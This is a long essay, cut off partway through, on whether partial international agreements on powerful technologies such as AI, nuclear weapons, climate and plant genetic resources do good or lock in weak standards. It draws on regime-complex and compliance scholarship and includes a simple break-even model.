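# Whether partial international institutions for powerful technologies help or entrench weak standards

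## What is a partial institution, and what would it mean for one to entrench a weak standard?

International agreements on powerful technologies, from nuclear weapons to industrial chemicals, are usually incomplete. Some countries stay out, some uses stay legal, the limits are mild, or nobody can punish a breach. One view is that such an agreement is still better than none, and that its members can tighten it later. The other is that it fixes a low standard in place and uses up the political will needed for a better agreement.

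Stewart Patrick leans towards the first view in *Good Enough Global Governance*. He argues that frustrated governments turn to informal groups and ad hoc venues, and that since the resulting clutter is here to stay, the task is to make it work as well as possible. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) also see merit in a patchwork in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, but they voice the second view's concern too, warning that states that lock in a badly designed central body for AI may face "a fate worse than fragmentation".

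At the end of 2026, governments negotiating a global treaty on plastic pollution faced this choice between accepting a narrower treaty and holding out for a wider one that might never come. Their talks had collapsed in August 2025 over opposition from oil-producing countries. When a new document appeared a year later, a leading scientist told the news agency AFP that the negotiations were heading in a less ambitious direction (Premium Beauty News, *Plastic pollution*). Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, an environmental group's press release of 2 December 2026, condemned the next revision, which excludes hydrocarbons from the treaty's scope. Delegates will probably work from that revision in Nairobi in March 2027.

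A partial institution is an international arrangement that falls short in membership, scope, strictness or power to enforce. Institutions include treaties, declarations and regular summits as well as organisations with a headquarters and staff. Political scientists also use a broader term, "regime". Cihon and colleagues adopt Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations.

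Most subjects now have several regimes. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, define a regime complex as a set of partly overlapping institutions, including more than one international agreement or authority, with no hierarchy among them. The lack of hierarchy is the most important part of this definition. When two rules conflict inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which one prevails, but countries have no agreed way to settle such conflicts between them. A government that loses in one forum can therefore reopen the matter in another. AI already has a regime complex of more than a hundred institutions, according to a mapping that *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) builds on.

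### Four ways of falling short

An institution is partial in membership when states that matter to the problem stay outside it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none.

Scope is the set of activities the rules cover. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

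Strictness is how much the rules demand of the activities they cover. The Sofia Protocol of 1988, one of two European air pollution agreements studied by Helm and Sprinz (1999), required its members only to bring nitrogen oxide emissions back to their 1987 level by 1994, with no cut below that level.

Enforcement is the power to penalise a breach. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues noted that many of the international organisations then taking up AI had no effective way to enforce anything or secure compliance.

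An agreement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985, the other agreement that Helm and Sprinz studied, required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels by 1993. Several countries in the same pollution regime refused to sign it, whereas the Sofia freeze won nearly universal support. One shortfall can also cause another. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) model two countries that start with 100% tariffs and agree to lower them. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, a 5% cut survives if each side answers cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods, but even the threat of suspending it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the model is right, negotiators who give up on enforcement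 largely give up on strict standards too.

### Depth, breadth and the form of a commitment

An agreement's strictness on paper is a poor guide to what it achieves, because governments may promise what they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes states' behaviour from what it would have been without the agreement. A treaty that demands a 30% cut from countries already on course to make one has no depth, even though its members will comply perfectly. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that plays few wrong notes because it picks easy music. Depth is harder to observe than compliance because measuring it requires an estimate of what states would have done without the agreement.

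Breadth is how many of the states that matter to the problem have joined, so a count of signatures can be misleading. If three countries build nearly all of some technology, an agreement among those three is broader than one among 150 others.

Negotiators often have to trade strict obligations against wide participation. Cihon and colleagues give the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as an example. A treaty with firm obligations would have needed the consent of the United States Senate, which negotiators did not expect to get. They settled on pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and the group only reviews progress, so that the American president could join without Senate consent. Every other party got the looser terms too, and American participation proved temporary.

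Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, codes of conduct and statements of principle. States can agree on them more quickly than on treaties, give up less sovereignty, and revise them more easily when a technology turns out differently from what they expected. Soft law can be more demanding than a treaty, although people often treat it as another word for weak rules. When the Sofia Protocol bound its members only to freeze nitrogen oxide emissions, eleven countries also signed a separate, non-binding declaration that they would cut theirs by about 30% by 1998.

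Verification is checking by others that a party does what it agreed to do. It involves collecting and analysing information, according to *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts. The panel adds that inspectors may be unable to detect a violation, or to confirm that what they detected is illicit, when dealing with some weapons or with goods that have both civilian and military uses. Verification is separate from enforcement, because an inspector who finds a breach cannot necessarily do anything about it. It may still change behaviour. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes held that a high probability of discovery deters a government even without sanctions, since it lowers what the government can expect to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues quote them on this but dispute their wider argument.

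### What counts as entrenchment

The second school describes two mechanisms, and either can occur without the other. Crowding out happens when a weak measure lowers the chance that states adopt a stronger one. Lock-in happens when a standard persists because it has become hard to change, even where a better one is available. A weak treaty could crowd out a rival in its first year, while attention and money are short, and never become hard to change. It could also leave the chance of a better treaty untouched for a decade and then prove impossible to replace because firms, ministries and inspectors have built their routines around it.

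Cihon and colleagues describe versions of both. A central AI body that survives without being effective could become a "blockade" against better efforts, and one that fails publicly could discredit later, wiser proposals. They also point out that early choices last a long time. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took its method of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose drafters had drawn on the European air pollution convention of 1979, and most countries still frame their climate pledges this way. This path dependence is not obviously bad, and it did not stop the ozone agreement from succeeding.

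To say that an institution entrenched a weak standard is to say that a stronger one would have been more likely without it. Persistence alone therefore proves little. If a weak treaty stays weak for thirty years, it may have blocked something better, or its members may never have wanted anything better, in which case the treaty reflects their reluctance and abolishing it would change nothing. Optimists who credit a weak treaty for a later strong one also need evidence of what would have happened without it, since a disaster or a cheap substitute might have produced the strong treaty anyway.

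### Better than what?

"Better than none" sounds like one comparison, yet people who argue about partial institutions make at least three.

One can compare a weak agreement with no agreement at all. Helm and Sprinz developed a way to do this for European sulphur emissions, which fell by 49% between 1980 and 1993. Much of that fall had other causes, probably including the collapse of Eastern Europe's economies. Using policy experts' judgments, they estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41% without the international regime. They then calculated that emissions would have fallen by 62% under a perfect regime, in which every country took full account of the damage its pollution did to the others. The actual regime thus accounts for about 8 of the possible 21 percentage points, a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

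Both schools can find some support in this result, but it is fragile because the 41% is an expert judgement. An error of one percentage point in that figure moves the score by about 0.05. If the true figure were 46%, the score would fall by half.

A second comparison is between the weak agreement and a stronger one that states could conclude now. A stronger agreement is available only if enough states would sign it. The perfect regime fails this test because it is what a single ruler of all Europe would have chosen, and nobody was offering it. What is available can also differ between groups of states. The eleven countries that promised to cut nitrogen oxides by 30% were willing to agree among themselves to more than a freeze, but that does not show the rest would have followed. When the states that matter would sign a stronger agreement, the case for the weak one is poor, and few people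 defend it.

A partial institution is hardest to compare with a stronger agreement that might come later. Nobody can sign that agreement today, and whether it ever comes may depend on what states do in the meantime. The two schools disagree mostly about this comparison.

### A break-even calculation

A small model helps to show what they disagree about. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let a weak agreement remove a share *a* of the harm from some technology, and let a strong one remove a larger share *s*. If states conclude the weak agreement, the strong one follows and replaces it with probability *q1*. If they do not, the strong one comes about with probability *q0*. The weak agreement is worth having when

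*a*(1 − *q1*) + *s* · *q1* > *s* · *q0*

On the left is the harm that states can expect to remove if they take the weak agreement: either they get stuck with it and remove *a*, or they move on and remove *s*. On the right is what they can expect if they wait. Rearranging gives the lowest value of *q1* at which the weak agreement still pays:

*q1* > (*s* · *q0* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the strong agreement would remove 80% of the harm, and states have a 40% chance of reaching it if they hold out. Holding out would then remove an expected 32% of the harm (0.8 × 0.4).

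| Share of harm the weak agreement removes | Chance of the strong agreement must stay above | Crowding out it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 4 points |
| 10% | 31% | 9 points |
| 20% | 20% | 20 points |
| 32% | 0% | 40 points |

The weaker an agreement is, the less it has to reduce the chance of a strong one to do net harm. A weak agreement that removes 20% of the harm does net good unless it cuts that chance from 40% to below 20%. One that removes only 5% does net damage if it lowers the chance by more than four points, a change too small for historians to detect. A weak agreement that removes 32% of the harm is worth as much by itself as waiting for the strong one, and one that removes more is worth having even if it permanently rules out the strong one. If the weak agreement raises the chance of the strong one, as the first school expects, it does net good however little harm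 it removes.

The starting chance *q0* matters as much as the weak agreement's own merits. If the strong agreement has an 80% chance without the weak one, then a weak agreement that prevents 20% of the harm is worth signing only if it leaves that chance above 73%. If the strong agreement has only a 10% chance, waiting for it prevents an expected 8% of the harm, so the weak agreement is better even if it rules out the strong one. Two people could therefore agree about how weak agreements affect later ones and still disagree about whether to sign, because the one who thinks a strong treaty is more likely has more reason to refuse the weak one.

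The model leaves out delay. In it, a strong agreement has the same value whenever it arrives. Yet agreements can take a long time, and Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A weak agreement that started at once would do some good over such a stretch. But it might also postpone the strong one by ten years without making it any less likely in the end, and the model would not count the harm from that delay.

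It also leaves out irreversible harm. The United Nations panel mentions the discovery of a secret international network trading in designs and materials for nuclear weapons, and no later treaty can recall a design that has already spread. When harm can't be undone, the strong agreement loses value with every year of waiting. That favours a weak agreement, but only if it slows the spread. Otherwise, all that matters is how soon the strong agreement comes.

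Finally, in the model a weak agreement at worst does nothing, but some real agreements cause harm. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and members did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. In the model, this side effect would make *a* smaller, and a similar one could make *a* negative for a weaker agreement. An agreement that added 5% to the harm would have to raise the chance of the strong agreement from 40% to about 44% to break even.

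## Are many imperfect institutions better than none?

The break-even calculation compared one weak agreement with one strong one. On most subjects, though, a new agreement joins several older institutions, and its effect depends partly on them. Many defenders of partial institutions therefore judge them as a group. They concede that each one has few members or weak powers, but argue that together they achieve more than any comprehensive treaty governments would sign.

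### "Good enough" governance

The phrase comes from development policy. In the early 2000s Merilee Grindle, a political scientist at Harvard, complained that aid donors gave poor countries ever longer lists of reforms. She urged donors to ask only for the minimum that progress required. Patrick applied her advice to relations between states in his 2014 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that the Lowy Institute's *Global governance falling apart, and that could be a good thing* reprints, he wrote that the major powers were giving up on comprehensive agreements among 193 UN members, and that smaller groups of the countries that mattered to a problem would instead split it into manageable parts. On climate change, that meant separate deals on fossil fuel subsidies, clean technology and deforestation.

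Small groups can also bring together governments that disagree on other issues. Patrick's *The New "New Multilateralism"* (2015) gives the example of the naval force that fought Somali pirates, which included ships from the United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. These countries did not first need a treaty to settle their other disputes.

The best evidence for the argument comes from finance. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, described financial institutions as "good enough" in a January 2013 blog post. In *The System Worked*, Drezner (2014) compared the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis with the Great Depression. World trade and industrial output fell faster at the start of the 2008 crisis than after the 1929 crash. Yet four years later, trade was more than 5% above its pre-crisis level, whereas four years into the Depression it was 25% below.

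Much of the response that Drezner credits came from informal groups. The central banks of a few rich economies cut interest rates together and agreed to supply one another with currency. The G20, a club of large economies with no founding treaty, agreed in 2009 to triple the reserves of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on standards that are not legally binding, negotiated a new set of rules in two years, compared with more than six for the previous set. The new rules tripled the amount of highest-quality capital that banks had to hold, and the committee kept its draft largely intact despite fierce resistance from the banks.

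Speed alone does not show that the institutions mattered. Drezner acknowledges that the G20's joint statements might only have recorded what each government wanted to do anyway, but he gives two reasons to think otherwise. First, Germany's finance minister mocked the "crass Keynesianism" of deficit spending in December 2008, but under pressure from other governments and economists Germany enacted the world's third-largest stimulus the next year. Second, members agreed to shift influence towards rising economies. The established powers gave up some of their own influence by doing so, so the agreement could not have simply reflected what every member already wanted.

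The German example is fairly persuasive. The shift of influence is weaker evidence, because the new IMF voting shares that governments agreed on in 2010 did not take effect until 2016. Compliance with G20 pledges rose from 61.5% after the London summit of 2009 to 77% after the Los Cabos summit of 2012, but Drezner concedes that the pledges had probably become more modest, which is the problem with compliance figures that Downs and colleagues identified.

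Whether the patchwork looks successful also depends on what it is compared with. Stephen Grenville, a fellow of the Lowy Institute, finds it easy to agree with Drezner if the alternative is the 1930s. That comparison supports the claim that the patchwork was better than a collapse of cooperation, but not that it was better than stricter rules would have been. The Basel Committee's earlier standards had arguably made the banking crisis worse. Finance in 2008 was also an unusually favourable case, since every large economy feared the same disaster at once. Patrick attributes the reforms to collective panic, and notes that the G20 lost momentum as the panic passed.

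### Why many centres might beat one

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation without a central authority. She favoured "polycentric" arrangements, in which many centres make decisions with some independence from one another. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), she recommended them for reducing greenhouse gas emissions too. People cut emissions more readily when they trust that others are doing the same, and Ostrom doubted that a policy adopted only at the global level could create that trust among citizens and firms. Many centres can also try different methods and compare the results.

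Ostrom recommended linking the small and medium-sized units through information networks and monitoring at every level, not leaving them unconnected. Without those links, nobody can tell which experiment worked, and a polluter can move its factory from a strict district to a lax one.

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by Robert Keohane and David Victor, argues for a loose set of institutions because governments differ widely in how much they want to cut emissions and how well they can deliver cuts. A single treaty that needs everyone's consent has to suit the least willing, whereas separate bodies let willing groups go further on the parts they care about. Separate bodies also suit a problem whose costs nobody can predict, because if a scheme for forests fails, governments can redesign it without renegotiating an agreement on power stations.

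Keohane and Victor limited this claim in two ways. They compared the loose set only with a politically feasible comprehensive treaty, not with an ideal one. They also expected it to do better only if it met six criteria, including coherence, accountability and fairness. Even then, they saw little reason to expect the resulting policies to halt global warming. In terms of the break-even calculation, they thought a strong treaty was so unlikely that climate negotiators had little to lose by accepting partial ones.

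Their criteria matter because an extra partial agreement can leave its own members worse off. The economist Jacob Viner showed this for trade in 1950. Suppose a country buys a machine from the cheapest foreign producer for $100 and adds a 20% tariff, so the buyer pays $120. A neighbouring country makes the same machine for $110. If the two neighbours sign a free trade agreement, the buyer switches to the neighbour and saves $10, but the treasury loses $20 of tariff revenue. The country as a whole loses $10 on every machine. By January 2015 governments had notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of 604 preferential agreements, Patrick reports, and economists still argue about whether such deals lead towards global free trade or away from it.

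### The objection that good enough isn't

Thomas Weiss, a scholar of the United Nations, answered Patrick and Drezner within weeks of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. In *Is 'Good-Enough' Global Governance Good Enough?*, Weiss (2014) accepts that charities, companies and informal groups do useful work, but he thinks they can do little to control new weapons or manage rivalry between great powers. He also thinks a growing patchwork gives an impression of progress and distracts governments from building organisations "with teeth". He points out that when a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons became possible, governments turned to the United Nations and the standing chemical weapons inspectorate to carry it out.

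This objection depends on whether stronger organisations are available. In *1945's Lesson*, Plesch and Weiss (2015) argue that they are, because governments built them in worse conditions. From 1942 the wartime allies set up a relief agency that moved 1% of the national income of its more fortunate members to liberated countries. They also supported a war crimes commission that backed the indictment of 36,000 people, and held the conference that created the IMF and the World Bank. Stalin's government took part, and Plesch and Weiss say today's leaders in Moscow and Beijing are no more difficult than he was.

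Patrick draws the opposite lesson from the same years. The founders of the 1940s worked in a crisis, with few existing organisations in the way and American power at its height. They also faced easier problems. The early trade rounds cut tariffs, while later ones had to deal with each country's health rules and public purchasing. Plesch and Weiss partly agree about the crisis, since they think the fear of conquest drove the allies to cooperate. They hope governments can learn to cooperate as closely without a catastrophe, but they don't identify a mechanism that would make this likely. Their history shows that strong institutions are possible, but it gives much less reason to expect one in an ordinary decade.

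Patrick had doubts of his own by 2015. He had hoped that the Major Economies Forum, a group of the 17 largest emitters, would break the deadlock in the UN climate talks, but it achieved almost nothing and mostly published summaries of its conversations. He also worried that bargains across subjects are harder to arrange when each subject has its own club. In a large general organisation, a country can give way on one matter in return for help on another. The nuclear powers, for example, won the support of many states with no interest in nuclear weapons by promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

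He also feared that clubs would weaken the formal organisations that everyone still needed. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, describe something close to this under the second Trump administration. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. Its health department then proposed spending about $2 billion to replicate the WHO's disease surveillance through bilateral agreements. That is about three times what the country used to pay the WHO each year, and the new system would lack the information that Russia and China send to it. Romero and Patrick warn of "zombie" institutions that survive on paper without money or authority, and they stress that such institutions are very hard to rebuild.

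The health case is weaker evidence against informal groups than it looks. The United States designed the substitute after it had left, so the substitute did not cause the departure. Romero and Patrick also accept that many UN bodies outlived their usefulness because staff and beneficiaries defended them, and that American pressure has started overdue conversations about reform. The main change between 2014 and 2026 was in the attitude of the most powerful member. A patchwork that supplements formal organisations while that member supports them can replace them if it withdraws its support.

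### How overlapping institutions move a standard

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They argued that such a complex changes how states negotiate. Diplomats must fit new rules to rules that already exist elsewhere. They choose where to negotiate as well as what to ask for, and they concentrate on the places where two sets of rules conflict. When they can't resolve a conflict, they often agree on vague wording and leave each government to work out the meaning as it applies the rules at home.

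Forum shopping is the simplest way to exploit overlapping institutions. A government, or sometimes a company, picks the institution whose rules suit it best from those that could handle its case. Whether this raises or lowers a standard depends largely on who chooses, because a party that must obey the rules has reason to pick the mildest ones, while a party that wants them applied has reason to pick the strictest.

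A dispute over magazines shows how a complainant can choose between institutions. In the 1990s Canada restricted American magazines that carried Canadian advertising. The United States could have complained under the North American Free Trade Agreement, but that agreement had an exemption for cultural industries. The United States instead went to the WTO, which had no such exemption, and won in 1997. This enforced a stricter rule on open trade, but it weakened protection for Canadian publishers by removing a safeguard that Canada had negotiated.

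Borrowers of development money can also choose between lenders. Diego Hernandez, in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), studied World Bank lending to African countries between 1980 and 2013. Countries that also received Chinese aid got World Bank loans with significantly fewer conditions, probably because the bank loosened its terms to keep its customers. This shows how a second source of money can weaken the rules attached to the first, though the borrowers were not necessarily worse off, since some of the conditions may have been bad for them.

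Governments can also create conflicts between rules on purpose, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor called strategic inconsistency. A state that cannot change a rule in the institution that made it writes an incompatible rule elsewhere to put pressure on the original. The United States did this to the International Criminal Court, which it had refused to join. After the court opened in 2002, American diplomats signed agreements in which about a hundred governments promised not to surrender Americans to it. The diplomats relied on a clause in the court's statute that stops it from asking a state to break certain other agreements. Lawyers disputed whether the clause covered these deals, but a government that had signed both the statute and one of the deals now had two promises to weigh against each other.

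European governments pressed for the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which lets a country restrict imports of genetically modified organisms while the scientific evidence is incomplete. WTO rules generally require a risk assessment first. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions, a WTO panel declined in 2006 to apply the protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it. The protocol's stricter environmental rule therefore did not bind the forum that could authorise trade penalties.

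A coalition dissatisfied with an institution can move a subject to an existing organisation with friendlier rules, or take the stronger step of founding a rival body, which requires more effort. *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, examines both as ways of using one institution to challenge another. The older institution's defenders then have to decide whether to concede reforms, and they have more reason to do so if the coalition can plausibly leave. If they refuse, the two bodies may compete for years.

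China's creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank followed this pattern. Rising economies had waited since 2010 for more votes at the IMF. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to keep Britain, Germany, France and Italy out of the new bank, but all four joined. The bank adopted environmental safeguards similar to those of the older banks, though many observers had feared it would lend without any. It also financed most of its first projects jointly with the older banks, which probably helped keep its standards up, since an older bank could insist on its own rules before contributing.

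A new body can also raise a standard that existing organisations have neglected. Rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, frustrated that nobody was dealing with money laundering. It began as a small group that wrote recommendations and publicly named the places that ignored them. The IMF and the UN Security Council later took up its standards, so rules written by a few governments came to apply far outside the group. Its founders wanted stricter rules than the larger organisations had produced, and they had the banks that everyone else needed to use.

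Working around a blocked institution is less effective when the country blocking it is the one whose conduct matters most. The United States has refused new judges for the WTO's appeal court since 2017, and in December 2019 the court fell below its quorum of three. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a court that cannot hear the appeal. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, describes how other members built an interim appeals arrangement that follows the WTO's own procedures. They have restored much of what they had lost for disputes among themselves. But the arrangement does not help a government with a complaint against the United States, which has not joined.

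Climate diplomacy offers a similar example. At the UN conference of 2025, about eighty countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but opponents led by Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked it. The supporters later met in Santa Marta, Colombia, and agreed to develop trade measures and other steps. Kahler notes that China, India and the United States, the three largest emitters, were absent. The meeting could be more ambitious than the UN conference, but it covered a much smaller share of global emissions.

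### Whom fragmentation serves

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that the proliferation of narrow agreements is partly deliberate. Powerful states prefer such agreements because weak states have strength only in numbers. A single broad negotiation lets weak states form a coalition and trade support across subjects, while narrow agreements separate the subjects and break up the coalition. Benvenisti and Downs also argued that powerful states favour one-off negotiations over permanent ones, avoid independent courts and secretariats where they can, and move to another venue when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker members.

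Drezner reached a similar conclusion in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), five years before his favourable verdict on the financial response. When there is one clear rule, other governments can easily see a breach. As rules multiply, a government that breaks one can often claim to be following another, and its sense of obligation weakens. Governments also need lawyers and specialists to work through the rules, and large states have more of them. Drezner feared that past a certain point, more rules would return world politics to a contest of power.

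Drezner's two works are more consistent than they first appear. He tentatively attributes the success of 2008 to the continuing power of the United States and the resilience of free-market ideas. A patchwork of institutions may work quickly when the strongest state wants what most others want, but it gives the other states little protection when the strongest state's aims differ from theirs.

A universal organisation may not protect weaker states any better, though Benvenisti and Downs suggest it would. The International Maritime Organization, a large formal body, spent more than a decade negotiating a plan to limit greenhouse gases from ships. Its members each have a vote, but this did not shield them from US pressure in October 2025, when President Trump threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Romero and Patrick report that several countries that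 had voted for the plan months earlier, including Jamaica and the Bahamas, then abstained or voted to postpone it.

Other research suggests that regime complexes may be less chaotic than they seem. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), Tyler Pratt examined more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on terrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He looked for deference, meaning that one organisation accepts another's rules instead of writing its own. Deference was common, and organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on separate parts of their subject, dividing the work without a central authority to make them do so.

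This is good news about conflict but not necessarily about fairness, because Pratt also found that organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones. Deference can save money and remove contradictions, but it can also produce rules that favour the powerful. Whether that lowers a standard depends on what the powerful members want. For example, deference spread strict rules against money laundering when rich countries wanted them.

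C. Randall Henning and Pratt built on this work in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (2023). They proposed sorting regime complexes by how much recognised authority some institutions have over others and how much the institutions' jobs differ. A state has little to gain from shopping between a body that sets standards and a body that lends money, because neither can do the other's job. It gains most when several bodies offer the same service and none has to defer to another. On this view, regime complexes vary in how hierarchical they are, rather than lacking hierarchy by definition, so the number of institutions working on a subject, which people often count for AI, is a poor guide to how well it is governed.

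### Seeds

Raustiala and Victor's case, plant genetic resources, shows these tactics in use over several decades. These resources are seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops. Most of the world's crop diversity is in developing countries, while most large seed companies are in rich ones. For much of the twentieth century, collectors took seeds from fields around the world without asking or paying, and governments treated wild and traditional varieties as a common heritage.

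Meanwhile, rich countries had begun to protect the varieties their own breeders produced. A 1961 convention, known by its French initials as UPOV, gave breeders exclusive rights to sell new varieties. A company could therefore collect a farmer's seed for free, breed a new variety from it, and hold rights over that variety.

Developing countries took their complaint to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where each country has one vote and they had a majority. In 1983 the organisation adopted an undertaking that declared plant genetic resources, including the advanced breeding lines of commercial companies, a heritage of mankind, available without restriction. This directly challenged UPOV, but the undertaking was not legally binding, and several rich countries with large seed industries refused to join or accepted it only with reservations. By 1989 the organisation's members had weakened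 the undertaking by agreeing to interpret it as compatible with breeders' rights.

Many developing countries concluded that free access was a poor bargain if it applied only to their own seeds, so they turned from common heritage to national ownership. The Convention on Biological Diversity, opened for signature in 1992, recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. Anyone who wants them needs the state's consent and must agree on terms, which may include sharing the benefits with it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

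Rich countries also changed forum. Developing countries had blocked tighter rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which had no strong means of enforcing its treaties. In the trade round that began in 1986, the United States and its partners could offer access to their markets in return for tighter rules. The resulting agreement on intellectual property, usually called TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and gave breeders protection that years of talks at WIPO had not. It obliges WTO members to protect plant varieties through patents or an effective system of their own design, and a country that fails to comply can face trade retaliation.

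From then on, most countries were subject to two conflicting bodies of law. The biodiversity convention called for companies to seek consent and share benefits, but TRIPS let them patent an invention without saying where its genetic material came from. Brazil, India and others proposed amending TRIPS to make patent applicants disclose the origin. The United States opposed the change, and the proposal stalled. Because only TRIPS could be enforced through trade retaliation, leaving the conflict unresolved favoured the breeders.

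In 2001, governments settled part of the conflict by adopting a treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. It set up a shared pool of 64 crops and types of forage plant. Anyone who takes seed from the pool signs a standard contract, and must pay into a common fund if they sell a product that others cannot freely use for further breeding. Recipients may not claim intellectual property that limits access to the material "in the form received". Negotiators could not agree on whether a company may patent a gene it has isolated from a seed, and this wording lets each side interpret the rule in its own way. Raustiala and Victor expected this kind of vagueness, which leaves the dispute to national patent offices and courts.

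Both sides kept turning to other forums afterwards. In their 2004 trade agreement with the United States, Central American countries promised to join the 1991 version of UPOV, which limits farmers' freedom to save and exchange protected seed more than the older version did. TRIPS did not require this. Developing countries went back to the World Intellectual Property Organization, whose members adopted a treaty in 2024 that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources. The treaty generally bars countries from cancelling a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraud.

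It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered "the standard", because the two sides wanted different things. Breeders gained stronger protection with real enforcement. Farmers in many countries lost some freedom to reuse seed. Countries of origin gained legal ownership and, after about thirty years, a disclosure rule with light penalties. Each side won texts in the forums where it was strong, but the rich countries' forum could penalize anyone who disobeyed.

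### Conflict and cost

The seed treaty also shows how overlap between institutions can become harmless. Under the biodiversity convention alone, a breeder who needs samples from twenty countries may have to negotiate twenty sets of terms. The treaty's standard contract replaces those negotiations for the crops in the pool, and later rules under the convention accommodate it. Because the convention's rules defer to the treaty's on these seeds, companies and governments gain little by playing the two institutions off against each other. The convention and TRIPS have no such arrangement.

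Governments need staff and money to take advantage of conflicting rules. They have to follow several negotiations at once, notice when wording in one affects their rights in another, and bring a case or threaten retaliation if they lose. According to Kahler, the United States had about 30,000 diplomatic staff at the end of 2023, China had 8,000, and India, one of the larger developing countries, had 4,888. A small state may have one official in Geneva to cover trade, health and intellectual property, who cannot attend meetings on all three at the same time.

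Poorer governments can pool their staff or rely on sympathetic charities, and developing countries did both in negotiations over seeds. But each additional forum stretches their staff further, while for a large state it mostly offers another place to pursue its aims. An extra institution is most likely to help when its rules fit those already in place and a small delegation can take part without giving up its work in another forum. If it duplicates an existing body and contradicts its rules, the governments able to work in both will have the most say over which rule prevails, and the standard will move in the direction they prefer.

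## Do shallow agreements become deeper over time?

Much of the case for a weak agreement rests on the expectation that it will become stricter over time. In the break-even calculation, this expectation is the reason to set *q1* higher than *q0*. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether it is reasonable, largely because they disagree about enforcement. If strict agreements need penalties and mild ones do not, members can comply with a mild agreement for years without showing that they would comply with a stricter one.

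### The managerial school

The optimists became known as the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They argue that no procedure could verify the overall level of compliance, so they treat this as a working assumption, which they find more plausible and useful than the rival assumption that states cheat whenever it pays. They cite Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which he identified only forty theoretically interesting cases where the country faced a serious question of whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

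On this view, most failures to comply happen because the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the staff or money to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed in ways nobody controls. Punishment does little to fix these problems. It is also hard to use, because only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and risky, because one act of retaliation can provoke another. Retaliating in kind makes even less sense for pollution, since a country that answers a breach by polluting more also harms the neighbours that complied. The managerial school therefore recommends talking through disputes, paying for technical help and making each state's conduct visible to the others.

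If this is right, a weak agreement can grow stricter without ever having penalties. But Chayes and Chayes warn that an agreement can fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The reply: an easy repertoire

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and penalties are rare, but they deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They offer a comparison with school orchestras. A school board member finds that her district's orchestras make about as few mistakes as a rival district's despite a 75% cut in rehearsals, and she concludes that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

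A formula shows where the limits in their tariff model come from. Let *b* be what a country gains in each period from mutual tariff cuts, and *g* the extra amount it gains in a period when it cheats. Its partner responds by suspending the deal for *n* periods. In the usual form of such models, cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *b*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ)

The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. With that value, the bracket equals 1.85 for the two-period suspension that protects a 5% tariff cut, and 19 for an endless suspension. At a tariff cut of 37.19%, *g* reaches the limit of 19 times *b*.

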